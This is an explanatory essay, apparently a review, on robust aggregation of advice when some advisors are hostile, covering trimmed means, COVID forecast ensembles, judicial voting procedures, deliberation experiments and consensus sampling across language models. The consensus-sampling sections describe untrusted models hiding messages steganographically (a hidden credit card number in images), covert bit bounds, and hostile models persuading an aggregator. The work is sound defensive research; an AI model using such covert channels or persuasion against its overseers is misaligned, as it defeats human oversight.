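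Guo and Kong study panels in which every advisor votes yes or no and the honest advisors are equally competent. The decision maker knows that k of the n advisors may be hostile but not how the honest advisors' errors are linked. Guo and Kong find the rule with the lowest worst-case regret when the decision maker has to commit to a rule before those links are determined and the attackers choose their votes.

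The rule returns a forecast between 0 and 1, and its absolute loss is the distance between the forecast and the truth. A forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.4 if the answer is yes (1). The decision maker can also choose yes with probability equal to the forecast, and the expected loss is then the probability of choosing wrongly.

Guo and Kong prove that the k-trimmed mean is the best rule under absolute loss, as long as the share of attackers isn't too large. If x of the n votes are yes, the forecast is

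f(x) = 0 if x ≤ k, (x−k)/(n−2k) if k < x < n−k, and 1 if x ≥ n−k

In the running example, where one of five advisors is captured, the forecast is 0 with zero or one yes votes, ⅓ with two, ⅔ with three, and 1 with four or five.

The captured advisor always votes for the wrong answer. If r of the four honest advisors are right, the rule puts a weight of at least (r−1)/3 on the right answer. Each honest advisor is right 70% of the time, so r averages 2.8, however their errors are linked. The average weight on the right answer is therefore at least (2.8−1)/3, or 60%.

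No other rule can guarantee more. To see why, suppose the honest votes follow this pattern and the captured advisor always opposes the truth:

| Truth | Honest yes votes | How often, given the truth | Captured advisor's vote | Total yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 60% | No | 4 |
| Yes | 1 | 40% | No | 1 |
| No | 3 | 40% | Yes | 4 |
| No | 0 | 60% | Yes | 1 |

Each honest advisor is still right 70% of the time. But the decision maker always sees either four yes votes or one, and when there are four, the correct answer is yes only 60% of the time. Someone who knew which advisors were honest would see 4, 1, 3 or 0 honest yes votes and could always identify the correct answer. Every rule therefore has a regret of at least 40 percentage points in this example, and the trimmed mean's regret is never more than 40 points in any situation.

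The other familiar rules have higher worst-case regret, at 44 points for plain averaging and 50 for a majority vote. Under the least favourable links, a majority vote with one captured member is right only 40% of the time.

For a yes-or-no decision, Guo and Kong recommend dropping k yes votes and k no votes, then following one of the remaining votes at random. In the running example, this rule is right at least 60% of the time, compared with 56% for following one of the five advisors at random. If the honest advisors' errors are independent, the rule is still right only about 60% of the time, while a majority vote is right 65.2% of the time. If no advisor is hostile, dropping a vote from each side lowers the guarantee from 70% to 62.5%.

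The same method works with more than two options. In one of the paper's examples, three of seventeen advisors may be hostile. Ten advisors choose one option, five choose another and two choose a third. Dropping three votes from each option leaves seven, two and none, so the decision maker picks the most popular option with probability 7/9 and the runner-up with probability 2/9.

### How much hostility a panel can bear

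Writing γ for the share of attackers and p for the honest advisors' competence, the worst-case regret of the trimmed mean is

regret = (1−p)(1−γ)/(1−2γ)

When each honest advisor is right 70% of the time, the regret is 30 points with no attackers, about 34 when attackers make up a tenth of the panel, 40 when they make up a fifth, and 45 when they make up a quarter. The regret depends only on the attackers' share of the panel, so twenty attackers in a panel of a hundred do as much harm as one in a panel of five.

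If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the regret reaches 50 points when two-sevenths of the panel is hostile, because on average only half of all the reports are then right. The same threshold applies to dropping a single suspect from an otherwise honest panel of five. Above that share, the best rule is to ignore everyone and always give the same answer. An honest majority is therefore necessary, but it is often not enough when the links between errors are unknown.

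The best rule is more cautious under squared loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. With the same five advisors, it forecasts 60% for four or five yes votes, 53% for three, 47% for two and 40% for one or none. To calculate these figures, the decision maker has to know how competent the advisors are. Guo and Kong show that without this knowledge, no rule has a better guarantee under squared loss than always forecasting 50%.

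They also tested their squared-loss rule on computer vision. They trained 100 classifiers to detect a particular kind of object, such as a cat, each on a random 20,000 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They then added hostile classifiers that always output the opposite of the honest majority's answer. Their rule had the lowest regret, but a majority vote came close. Averaging did well against a few hostile classifiers but much worse against many.

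On plain accuracy, the majority vote and a randomised version of the trimmed mean both scored about 96%, compared with about 98% for a model trained on all the pictures. Following one randomly chosen classifier did poorly. When only a few classifiers were added and their answers were random rather than deliberately wrong, averaging did better than the new rule, which is designed for deliberate attacks.

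The test provides little evidence about the hard cases in the theory. The honest classifiers were right 85% to 90% of the time, so the honest majority usually had a large lead, and no one had arranged the classifiers' errors to suit the attacker. Almost any rule that limits extreme influence will work in those conditions.

### One liar against one expert

The trimmed mean's guarantee requires the honest advisors to be equally well informed. Guo and Kong also find that when honest advisors report probabilities and some may know far more than others, a single attacker can make all advice on a yes-or-no question useless.

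Suppose one honest advisor knows the answer and reports 0 or 1, while the other honest advisors know nothing and report 0.5. An attacker waits for the expert's report and gives the opposite one. Whatever the truth, the decision maker sees one 0, one 1 and several 0.5s. The best forecast is 0.5, with a squared loss of ¼, although someone who knew which advisors were honest would have made no error. Adding more uninformed advisors does not reduce this loss. On a question with m possible answers, m−1 attackers can hide the expert's answer in the same way by each claiming to be certain of a different wrong answer.

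This is the worst form of the bridge inspector's problem. It also shows that independent errors help little once somebody is lying. Two honest forecasters with independent information can keep their worst-case regret below 0.0226, as the section on linked errors described. With an attacker on the panel, worst-case regret is ¼ no matter how many honest forecasters there are.

Guo and Kong bound the damage k attackers can do in terms of S, the most that changing k reports could alter the ideal forecast across all the situations the decision maker considers possible. Under squared loss, the worst-case regret is at most S². For example, if no single advisor could ever move the ideal forecast by more than 0.1, one attacker can add no more than 0.01 to the loss. Guo and Kong also prove a lower bound proportional to S², with a constant that depends on how rare the rarest pattern of reports is. A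 panel is therefore safest when several advisors hold each important piece of evidence. If only one inspector has seen a bridge, adding a second inspector will help much more than a better averaging formula.

### Consensus sampling

People often ask language models for a letter or a computer program, and there is no median of several letters or programs. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probabilities that models assign to text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability that the model would write that answer. Every model on a panel can therefore calculate a probability for the same candidate answer, and a rule can limit how much the highest probabilities count.

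Their method, consensus sampling, needs two settings. One is s, the number of the n models that the decision maker assumes are safe, without knowing which. The other is R, the number of attempts allowed. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and have it write a candidate answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the n models would have written that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all n.
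4. If the answer is rejected, go back to the start. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and three possible outputs, a, b and u, of which u is unsafe. The decision maker assumes that two of the models are safe, so s is 2.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the lowest two | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
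| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 75% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0 | 0% |

Averaging the three models, which is the same as using the answer of one picked at random, produces *u* 30% of the time. Consensus sampling never produces *u*, because neither of the other models would write it. Each round has a 25% chance of returning *a*, a 25% chance of returning *b* and a 50% chance of rejection. With a limit of five rounds (*R* = 5), the method abstains about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

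Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of producing a given answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average probability across the s safest models, whichever they are. Summed over all unsafe answers, the risk per round is therefore no greater than the average risk of those s models, and there are at most R rounds. If each of them would write malicious code once in a million answers and R is 5, the risk is at most five in a million, whatever the other models do.

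The decision maker doesn't need to recognise an unsafe answer, which matters because inspection can't find some dangers. In steganography, for example, a model hides a message inside an ordinary-looking picture or text, sometimes in ways that no examination of the output can reveal. But a model that is hiding a message gives its own output a much higher probability than an ordinary model would, and consensus sampling detects this difference. Kalai and colleagues show that the untrusted models can pass on at most log₂(R+1) bits per answer, or about 2.6 bits when R is 5, though these bits can add up over many answers.

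The method trims only the high probabilities, because a hostile model does harm by making a bad answer likely. A hostile model can also assign low probabilities to good answers, but this only makes the panel abstain more often. In the example, if model 3 put all its probability on u, the abstention rate would rise from 3% to 5%.

Kalai and colleagues first consider taking the median of the models' probabilities for each answer. This would also rule out u, but they know of no efficient way to draw answers from the resulting distribution, and taking the median requires most of the models to be safe. The risk bound for consensus sampling doesn't require a safe majority, but setting s too high or too low causes problems. With s = 3 in the example, consensus sampling accepts every candidate and produces u 30% of the time. With s = 1, a single hostile model can make the panel abstain every time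 by assigning zero probability to every answer the others might give.

### Overlap and abstention

Consensus sampling works only if the safe models would often give the same answers. The measure of this is overlap, found by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each answer and adding these up. In the example, models 1 and 2 overlap by 0.5 on a and 0.4 on b, for a total of 0.9. If Δ is the overlap and a majority of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

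(1 − Δ/s)ᴿ

In the example, this gives 5%, the same as the attack just described. If the two safe models overlapped by only 0.2, the limit would be 0.9ᴿ, and the decision maker might need 22 attempts to bring the limit below 10%. More attempts also weaken the risk bound, which grows in proportion to R. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method has both a lower worst-case risk and a lower abstention rate.

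Long answers are the main difficulty. Two safe models may agree completely on what to say but phrase it differently. Small differences in wording or punctuation multiply over a long text until the overlap is close to zero, so the panel abstains on nearly everything. The method is better suited to answers with few acceptable forms, such as a yes or no, a chemical formula or a person's name. Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models write short hints for a small trusted model, which then writes the answer, but they largely leave this to future work.

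Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images using Janus-Pro-7B, a text-to-image model. Two of the three sources were ordinary runs of the model, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, while picking a source at random would have done so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 10% with three and none with four. The test was easy, as they acknowledge. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out.

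Abstention can also make ordinary votes more accurate on the questions they answer. Suppose the panel in the running example answers only when at least four of its five advisors agree. If all five are honest, the panel answers 56% of questions and gets 94.5% of those right, compared with 83.7% when it answers everything. If one advisor has been captured, the panel answers 32% of questions and gets 74% of those right, compared with 65.2% when it answers everything.

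Requiring unanimity would backfire, because a compromised advisor could reject every correct answer, so the panel would agree unanimously only on wrong ones. The threshold for agreement therefore has to allow for as many dissenters as there may be compromised advisors. In consensus sampling, the setting s does this.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling because it may abstain too often to be useful and because hostile models can coordinate to lower the probabilities of good answers. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, works the same way until R candidates have been rejected. It then shortlists the s rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance, or all R if that is fewer, and returns the one whose n−s highest probabilities have the largest sum, rather than abstaining.

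That last step brings back the influence that consensus sampling was designed to remove, because the highest probabilities may come from the hostile models. In the example with a, b and u, the method reaches this step 3% of the time. If at least four of the five rejected candidates were u, then u is on the shortlist, and its top probability of 0.9 is higher than the 0.6 for a and the 0.5 for b. The method therefore returns u about 1% of the time, while the original never does. The paper's risk bound includes an extra term for this step, which shrinks as R grows but isn't negligible when R is small.

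In simulations based on the output probabilities of small Qwen models, the new method produced more results from safe models than consensus sampling did, but also more from unsafe ones. Averaged over three kinds of attack, 77% of the new method's final results came from safe models and about 23% from unsafe models. For consensus sampling, the shares were 13% and about 12%. It abstained the other 76% of the time, and the 13% figure counts those abstentions as failures.

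Neither comparison shows which method is better. When the methods did give an answer, about half of consensus sampling's answers came from safe models, compared with 77% of the alternative's. However, an answer from an unsafe model isn't necessarily unsafe, and consensus sampling tends to accept one only if the safe models could easily have written it too. The choice depends mostly on what happens after an abstention. A programmer who can write the code by hand loses an afternoon, so avoiding an abstention isn't worth doubling the risk of accepting a planted flaw. Someone with no other source of advice might reasonably accept that risk.

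### Evidence from Covid-19 forecasts

Pandemic forecasting provided a long test of the mean against the median. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each team gave several figures for future deaths or cases, from a low one that the outcome would probably exceed to a high one that it probably wouldn't. The Hub took the mean of the teams' figures at each level until July 2020, when it switched to the median.

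*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compares the mean and the median as ways to combine teams' forecasts. In most weeks the two did about equally well, but occasionally the mean failed badly because one team's forecast was wildly off. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's data showed a large spike in reported deaths, which were reassigned to earlier dates a week later. Some teams' forecasts for the state differed from others' by several orders of magnitude. For most combinations of period and target, the median had both a better average score and a better worst score than the mean, often by a wide margin.

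The European hub, which covered 32 countries, also had trouble with the mean. It began with the mean in March 2021 and switched to the median that July, after highly anomalous forecasts had made its combined ranges extremely wide. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of combining the forecasts and found that choosing the median over the mean made the most difference, whether or not the models were weighted. When Ray and colleagues ran their own methods on the European data, the mean's forecasts of deaths scored about 666 points worse on average than the median's, a gap so large that they left it off their chart.

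*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* combined six forecasts of Polish deaths in late November 2020. One model predicted a resurgence, which pulled the mean noticeably above the median. The study also found that taking the median of a few widely differing forecasts can produce oddly shaped ranges. With six models, the middle value may jump from one group of similar forecasts to another between one quantile level and the next.

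*Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* attributes outlying forecasts to computing errors, false assumptions early in the pandemic, data updates and changes in definitions. Nobody was trying to mislead the hubs, so their experience is good evidence that the median protects against faults, but weaker evidence that it protects against attacks. An attacker who knew that the hub used a median would do better to submit a plausible number just above or below the middle than an absurd one.

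The choice between the mean and the median matters much less when there are no wild forecasts. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of smaller panels from the European forecasts for five countries and got very similar results with both methods. Their selection contained no clearly poor models. Most of the improvement came from increasing the panel from two models to about four, and picking the models with the best recent scores did not consistently help. They advise combining around four to six models with an unweighted median.

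The median also had disadvantages. The hub's forecasts of US cases tended to be too low, and taking the median made them even lower than taking the mean did. In July 2021, only one model in the US hub predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. It had by far the best score at the time, but the median gave it no more weight than any other model. A few weeks later, it was still predicting growth as the wave subsided, and it had the worst score of all. Ray and colleagues considered screening out extreme forecasts before combining the rest, but they warn that in an epidemic, where cases can grow exponentially, one or two outliers are sometimes the only accurate models.

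## Dividing the question among separate advisors

Compartmentalised aggregation limits which answers an advisor can move, whereas the median and the trimmed mean limit how far one advisor can move an answer. A decision maker can confine each advisor to part of the question or stop the advisors from influencing each other before they report.

### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct broke it. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, gives an example in which the judges disagree like this:

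| | Valid contract? | Conduct broke it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers to the three questions are inconsistent, even though each judge's answers are consistent. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on the first two questions and works out liability from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court votes only on liability, and the defendant is not liable.

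A decision maker who thinks an advisor may be compromised has to treat some questions as premises and others as conclusions. Dietrich and List considered rules that accept any consistent set of opinions, always answer every question, and decide each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. They proved that when the questions are linked as they are here, the only such rules that never produce contradictory answers either copy one fixed advisor on everything or reverse all of that advisor's answers. Relying on one advisor in either way is a bad idea when anyone on the panel may be compromised.

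Which procedure is more accurate depends on the truth. Take three honest advisors who are each right 70% of the time on each premise, with independent errors. They accept the conclusion only if they accept both premises. The group then reaches the right conclusion this often:

| | Both premises true | One false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each premise | 61.5% | 83.1% | 95.3% |
| Vote on the conclusion | 48.5% | 88.6% | 97.7% |

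When both premises are true, a majority of three gets each one right 78.4% of the time, and both right 0.784² = 61.5% of the time. A single advisor gets both right 49% of the time. That is worse than a coin flip, so by Condorcet's theorem, adding advisors makes a majority vote on the conclusion less accurate. With twenty-one advisors, voting on the premises is right about 95% of the time and voting on the conclusion 46%. List notes that this happens whenever advisors are right less than 70.7% of the time (the square root of one half) on each of two premises.

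When one premise is false, an advisor accepts the conclusion only by being right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which happens 21% of the time. A vote on the conclusion goes wrong only if at least two of the three advisors do this. A vote on the premises can go wrong even if only one advisor accepts both premises, as Judge 1 does in the court example. Voting on the premises is more accurate overall when the conclusion is true more than 30% of the time, assuming that exactly one premise is false whenever the conclusion is false.

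If one of the three advisors has been captured and both premises are true, the group is right only 24% of the time, whether it votes on the premises or on the conclusion, because the two honest advisors have to get all four of their judgments right. If one premise is false, the attacker's best plan under premise voting is to tell the truth about the true premise and lie about the false one. The group is then right 53.6% of the time, compared with 62.4% if it votes on the conclusion. If the attacker lied about both premises under premise voting, the group would be right 75% of the time. A captured advisor can therefore have a good record on some of the premises and still be trying to make the group decide wrongly.

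List gives a historical example of the same temptation. In the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, about a third of the members wanted to destabilise the regime and opposed a second chamber because they thought it would bring stability. If the Assembly had voted on the premises, these members could have helped defeat the second chamber by pretending to believe it would not bring stability. Whoever chooses the premises can also influence the result.

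### Panels of specialists

Under List's distributed premise-based procedure, different advisors vote on different premises. The drawback is that fewer advisors vote on each premise, but advisors who concentrate on one premise may become better at judging it.

Specialising doesn't have to raise accuracy by much for splitting the group to help. In List's example, twenty people are each right 60% of the time on two questions. If all of them vote on both, the majority is right on each question 75.5% of the time. If they split into two panels of ten and specialising raises their accuracy to 70%, each panel's majority is right 85.0% of the time. These figures count ties as failures, and they rise to 81.4% and 90.1% if a coin toss settles ties. For fifty people who start at 60%, splitting into two panels is better if specialising raises their accuracy above 63.9%. With fifty-two people and four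 questions, their accuracy has to rise above 69.2%.

None of List's advisors is compromised. Suppose instead that there are two questions and six advisors, one of whom always gives the wrong answer. The decision maker can form two panels of three, one for each question, or let all six vote on both and settle ties with a coin flip. The table shows the expected number of right answers out of two. The specialists in the second row are right 80% of the time on their own question and 60% on the other, so their average accuracy is still 70%.

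| | Two panels, all honest | One pool, all honest | Two panels, one captured | One pool, one captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill (70% on both) | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Specialists (80% and 60%) | 1.79 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.37 |

When the advisors are equally skilled, the panel without the captured advisor is right 78.4% of the time. The other panel is right only if both of its honest members are, which happens 49% of the time. The pool is right 68.3% of the time on each question. The captured advisor therefore lowers one panel's accuracy by 29 percentage points and leaves the other's unchanged, while it lowers the pool's by 15 points on each question. The total loss is almost the same. Dividing the advisors confines the fault to one question but increases its effect there, because the captured advisor is one of three voters instead of one of six. The pool is more accurate on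 average, as it is when every advisor is honest, because it uses more votes on each question.

With specialists, the result is reversed. The panel with the captured member is right 64% of the time and the other panel 89.6%, while the pool is right 64.9% of the time on the captured advisor's own subject and 71.9% on the other. The pool does badly because it gives advisors who are right 60% of the time the same vote as those who are right 80% of the time. Log-odds weights would fix this. A specialist's vote would weigh 1.39 and the three non-specialists' votes 1.22 together, so on an honest panel the specialists' majority would always win. Confining advisors to their own subjects therefore loses no accuracy in this case.

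The gain from specialising can also be smaller than this. If each advisor is right 70% of the time when they all vote on every question, panels match the pool once specialising raises their accuracy to 74.4% with everyone honest, or 73.4% with one advisor captured. These thresholds are close, so the main reason to divide the work is a difference in skill, and a suspected takeover adds only slightly to the case.

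Panels can also help when an advisor is dishonest about only one subject, for example because it sells a product. If all six advisors are equally skilled and the decision maker knows which advisor and subject to worry about, assigning that advisor to the other question gives 1.57 right answers, compared with 1.52 for the pool. Assigning it at random gives only 1.42. Panels are therefore better than the pool only if the decision maker is at least about 84% sure of choosing the safe subject.

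The expected number of right answers is a fair measure when the two questions matter separately, as they did for the health agency that used cough to decide on one treatment and fever to decide on another. It is less suitable when one decision depends on both answers. In the takeover example from the first section, a corrupt engineer who alone judges the factory can't affect the advice on the contracts. But if the company will buy only when the factory and the contracts are both sound, that engineer can block any purchase, though he can't push through one that the lawyers reject.

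### Whether advisors should confer

The other form of compartmentalisation keeps advisors from talking to each other before they report. Journals do this with referees, who usually don't know each other's names, while governments and companies often ask a panel for one agreed recommendation.

Catonini and colleagues compare the two arrangements for advisors who want to look competent. The possible answers are yes and no, and everyone knows beforehand which is more likely. Each of two advisors gets a private hint about the truth, and the decision maker later learns the truth and judges the advisors by it. Suppose no is 75% likely beforehand and each hint is right 70% of the time. An advisor whose hint points to yes still thinks no is more likely, and so expects to look better by saying no. Separate advice then carries no information, and the decision maker who goes with no is right 75% of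 the time.

If the two advisors can talk first, they may find that both hints point to yes. Together, the hints outweigh the prior belief and make yes 64.5% likely, so the advisors are willing to answer yes. The decision maker is then right 80.5% of the time. This works until the prior belief in no reaches about 80.6%. Above that, neither arrangement produces any information.

Letting advisors confer does harm when the prior belief is weaker than a single hint. If "no" is 60% likely beforehand, separate advisors report their hints truthfully, but advisors who confer do not. When their hints conflict, the hints cancel out and both advisors still think "no" is more likely, so neither wants to admit to a hint of "yes". Their joint report can distinguish only two cases. In the version that works for the widest range of prior beliefs, those cases are two hints of "yes" and everything else.

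This loss doesn't matter for a choice between yes and no, where the decision maker is right 74.2% of the time with either separate or joint advice. It does matter if there is also a safe option, such as waiting. When both separate reports are no, the probability that no is right is 89%, and when they conflict, it is 60%. The joint report merges these cases into one, where the probability is 73%. If a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and waiting 0.75, the decision maker earns an average of 0.805 with separate advice, 0.759 with joint advice and 0.75 by waiting without asking anyone. Catonini and colleagues mention the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where an overall recommendation to fly hid the views of experts who thought the shuttle wasn't ready.

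Larger groups of advisors gain more from conferring, because their combined evidence can overcome a stronger prior belief. When the prior belief is stronger than any one advisor's evidence, adding advisors who don't confer doesn't help. But according to Catonini and colleagues, Fehrler and Janas (2020) found that consulting experts individually can be better when information takes effort to gather, because each expert then has a stronger reason to do the work.

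The advisors in this model have no reason to deceive each other, because each one's reputation depends only on its own hint. But a compromised advisor could lie to its colleague about its hint and so corrupt both of them. If the two gave a single joint report, the decision maker wouldn't see any disagreement.

### When people see each other's estimates

The best-known experimental evidence for keeping people apart comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them for figures such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border. Each student sat alone at a computer, answered every question five times, and was paid for each estimate close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average estimate, all the individual estimates, or nothing.

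When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. When the twelve estimates were ranked, the truth lay about one place further from the middle than in groups that saw no one else's estimates. The students also became more confident.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed that they had but saw no contradiction. For squared errors, an identity connects the two levels:

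error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Suppose the truth is 100 and three advisors say 80, 110 and 140. The mean is 110, so its squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is 700 and the diversity is 600. After hearing each other, the advisors say 105, 110 and 115. The average individual squared error falls to 117 and the diversity to 17, so the squared error of the mean is still 100. Every advisor except the middle one has improved, but the range of advice no longer includes the truth. A decision maker who sees only the second set of estimates would be more confident than one who sees only the first, with no good reason.

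The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. The error of the combined estimate fell slightly, and it fell most when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the particular questions they asked. A few estimates were so high that the ordinary average was too high, and seeing it raised the estimates of a group whose typical estimate was too low. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) also calls the result surprising, since earlier work had found that giving people statistics or arguments as feedback improved accuracy.

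Lorenz and colleagues removed four estimates from their experiment as "fun moves". Some came from students who entered an enormous number to see how much the group's average would rise.

### Small groups that talk

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let people talk to each other, whereas the students in Zurich could see numbers but not reasons. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Afterwards, each person answered all eight again alone. The main comparisons use the 280 groups with complete answers.

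The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of the 1,400 initial answers. Time to think again doesn't explain this, because on questions that nobody discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. Simple rules for combining the first guesses don't explain it either. The researchers tried seven, including taking the median and following the most confident member, and the groups' answers were more accurate than the results of any of them. In a second experiment, with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was again more accurate than the average of all 5,180 initial answers from the event.

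Part of the benefit came from keeping the groups separate. Discussion brought answers within each group closer together but pushed the groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors could cancel. Averaging the final answers of people who each came from a different group gave 26% less error on average than averaging the final answers of whole groups.

The findings are less encouraging for someone with only five advisors, because one group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five independent answers. Two groups' answers were likewise no better than the average of ten independent ones. The study shows that several small discussions can beat no discussion, but it didn't compare them with a single discussion among the whole crowd.

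Small groups, like panels, also concentrate a dishonest advisor's influence. One of twenty separate estimates has a twentieth of the weight in the average. If the twenty advisors form four groups and the dishonest one persuades their group, that advisor's answer gets a quarter of the weight. But a trimmed mean of the four group answers would stay within the range of the other three, while a single discussion among all twenty would leave no answers formed without the dishonest advisor.

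In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) studied what successful groups do. They first repeated the experiment with 125 groups of four in online chatrooms. On a standardised scale, the average of a group's first guesses had an error of 1.18, and its agreed answer had an error of 0.72. Some groups mostly traded their initial numbers, while others broke the problem into parts, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each, which gives 350 metres, 26 metres too high.

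Groups that relied more on breaking up the problem made smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). Their initial guesses had not been better. In a second study, groups told to break up the problem did better than groups told to combine their guesses. In a third, the method helped more when people used it together than when they used it alone. So dividing a question into parts can help even when the advisors are not separated.

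Discussion can also help language models. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found a similar gain when models estimated the number of disks in a jar. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that discussion improved forecasts by groups of different models but not by copies of one model.

### Who pulls the group, and which way

Discussion has mixed results partly because some people have more influence than others. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, reason that if one member persuades the others, the group's average moves towards that member's estimate. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the chance that this shift improves the average is roughly the share of members whose first estimates lie on the same side of the average as the truth.

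Suppose five advisors give estimates of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 400, for an average of 140. If the true value is 100, it is below the average, and so are four of the five estimates, so a persuasive advisor chosen at random will probably move the group in the right direction. If the true value is 200, only the estimate of 400 is on the correct side of the average, and a persuasive advisor chosen at random will probably move the group in the wrong direction. The decision maker can't tell from the estimates alone which case applies.

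Experience with similar questions can help in deciding whether to give some advisors more influence than others. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the one in Zurich. Unequal influence tended to reduce error when the first estimates included a few extremely high ones, and to increase it when they were spread evenly around the middle. A randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of the extreme estimates, so they usually pull the average away from them. Using the median would also reduce the effect of extreme estimates, without giving anyone extra influence.

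Unlike a randomly chosen leader, a hostile advisor will pull the group away from the truth if it knows where the truth is, and it will try to be persuasive. Letting advisors exchange only numbers limits what it can do. Becker and colleagues expect exchanging numbers to have a steadier effect than open discussion, since people can then gain influence only by refusing to change their estimates. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Reply to Bruggeman*, point out that a group's average can improve if accurate people hold more firmly to their own estimates, but a hostile advisor can also hold firmly to a false one.

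### Pieces held by different advisors

Keeping advisors apart reduces accuracy most when no single advisor can work out the answer. In the two-coin example from the first section, each advisor sees one coin, and the answer is yes if the coins differ. Each advisor alone can only say 50%, but if they talk, they know the answer for certain.

The decision maker could get the same result without letting the advisors talk to each other, by asking each one what its coin shows. This is the premise-based procedure again, so separation does no harm if the decision maker knows which pieces to ask for, but often they don't. An engineer may know about a faulty machine and a lawyer about a clause that makes the buyer liable for it, without either of them or the buyer realising that the two facts are connected. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) describes deliberation as a way to pool such scattered evidence,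 but in its simulations the benefit depends on how people acquire their evidence and how varied it is at the start.

Biased advisors may also be more willing to reveal evidence as a group. Catonini and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Wolinsky in which each expert holds one piece of evidence and needs more total evidence than the decision maker does to favour acting. An expert asked alone hides a favourable piece, because it affects the decision only when the total is too low for the expert to want action. A group that finds it has many favourable pieces will report them.

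Discussion also helps when an advisor can prove its point. If only one member of five has found the right answer to a mathematical puzzle, a majority vote discards that answer, but in a discussion that member can show the others why they are wrong. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* reviews studies of this effect and notes that the strength of the argument, not the speaker's confidence, predicts whether the majority changes its mind. Discussion should therefore favour honest advisors on questions where anyone can check a proof, but it offers much less protection where the best argument is only the most plausible one.

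Combining partial answers also makes the final answer fragile. Suppose a different three advisors have seen each of the two coins, and each advisor reports correctly 70% of the time. Combining the majority report on each coin gives the right answer 66.1% of the time. If an attacker captures one of the six advisors, that falls to 49.4%, slightly worse than chance. A decision maker can limit the damage from advisors conferring by collecting everyone's answers first, letting them talk, and then asking again, as Navajas and colleagues did. The first answers show what each advisor thought before the discussion, and comparing them with the second shows whose view the others adopted.

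## When a person or a language model reads all the advice at once

Many decision makers read all the advice and then decide, without counting votes or averaging forecasts. A minister might do this with five briefing papers. Similarly, in many AI systems, several models write answers and another model reads them all before writing the final one. Like naive aggregation, this method pools all the advice, and it relies on the reader to notice if an advisor is dishonest.

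A voting rule limits in advance how much one advisor can influence the result. In a panel of five, a compromised advisor decides the result only when the other four are tied, however persuasive its report is. A person or model that reads all five reports at once has no such safeguard, and may adopt the answer in one persuasive report even though the other four contradict it.

A reader can also do better than any vote. In the running example, at least one of the four honest advisors is right 99.2% of the time, so a reader who always recognised a correct argument would almost never be wrong. Suppose instead that the reader follows the majority of the honest advisors, except on a share q of questions where the captured advisor persuades it. It is then right 78.4% × (1−q) of the time, which is worse than the vote's 65.2% once q exceeds about 17%. Whether reading beats voting therefore depends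 on how often good and bad arguments persuade the reader.

### One deceptive model among seven

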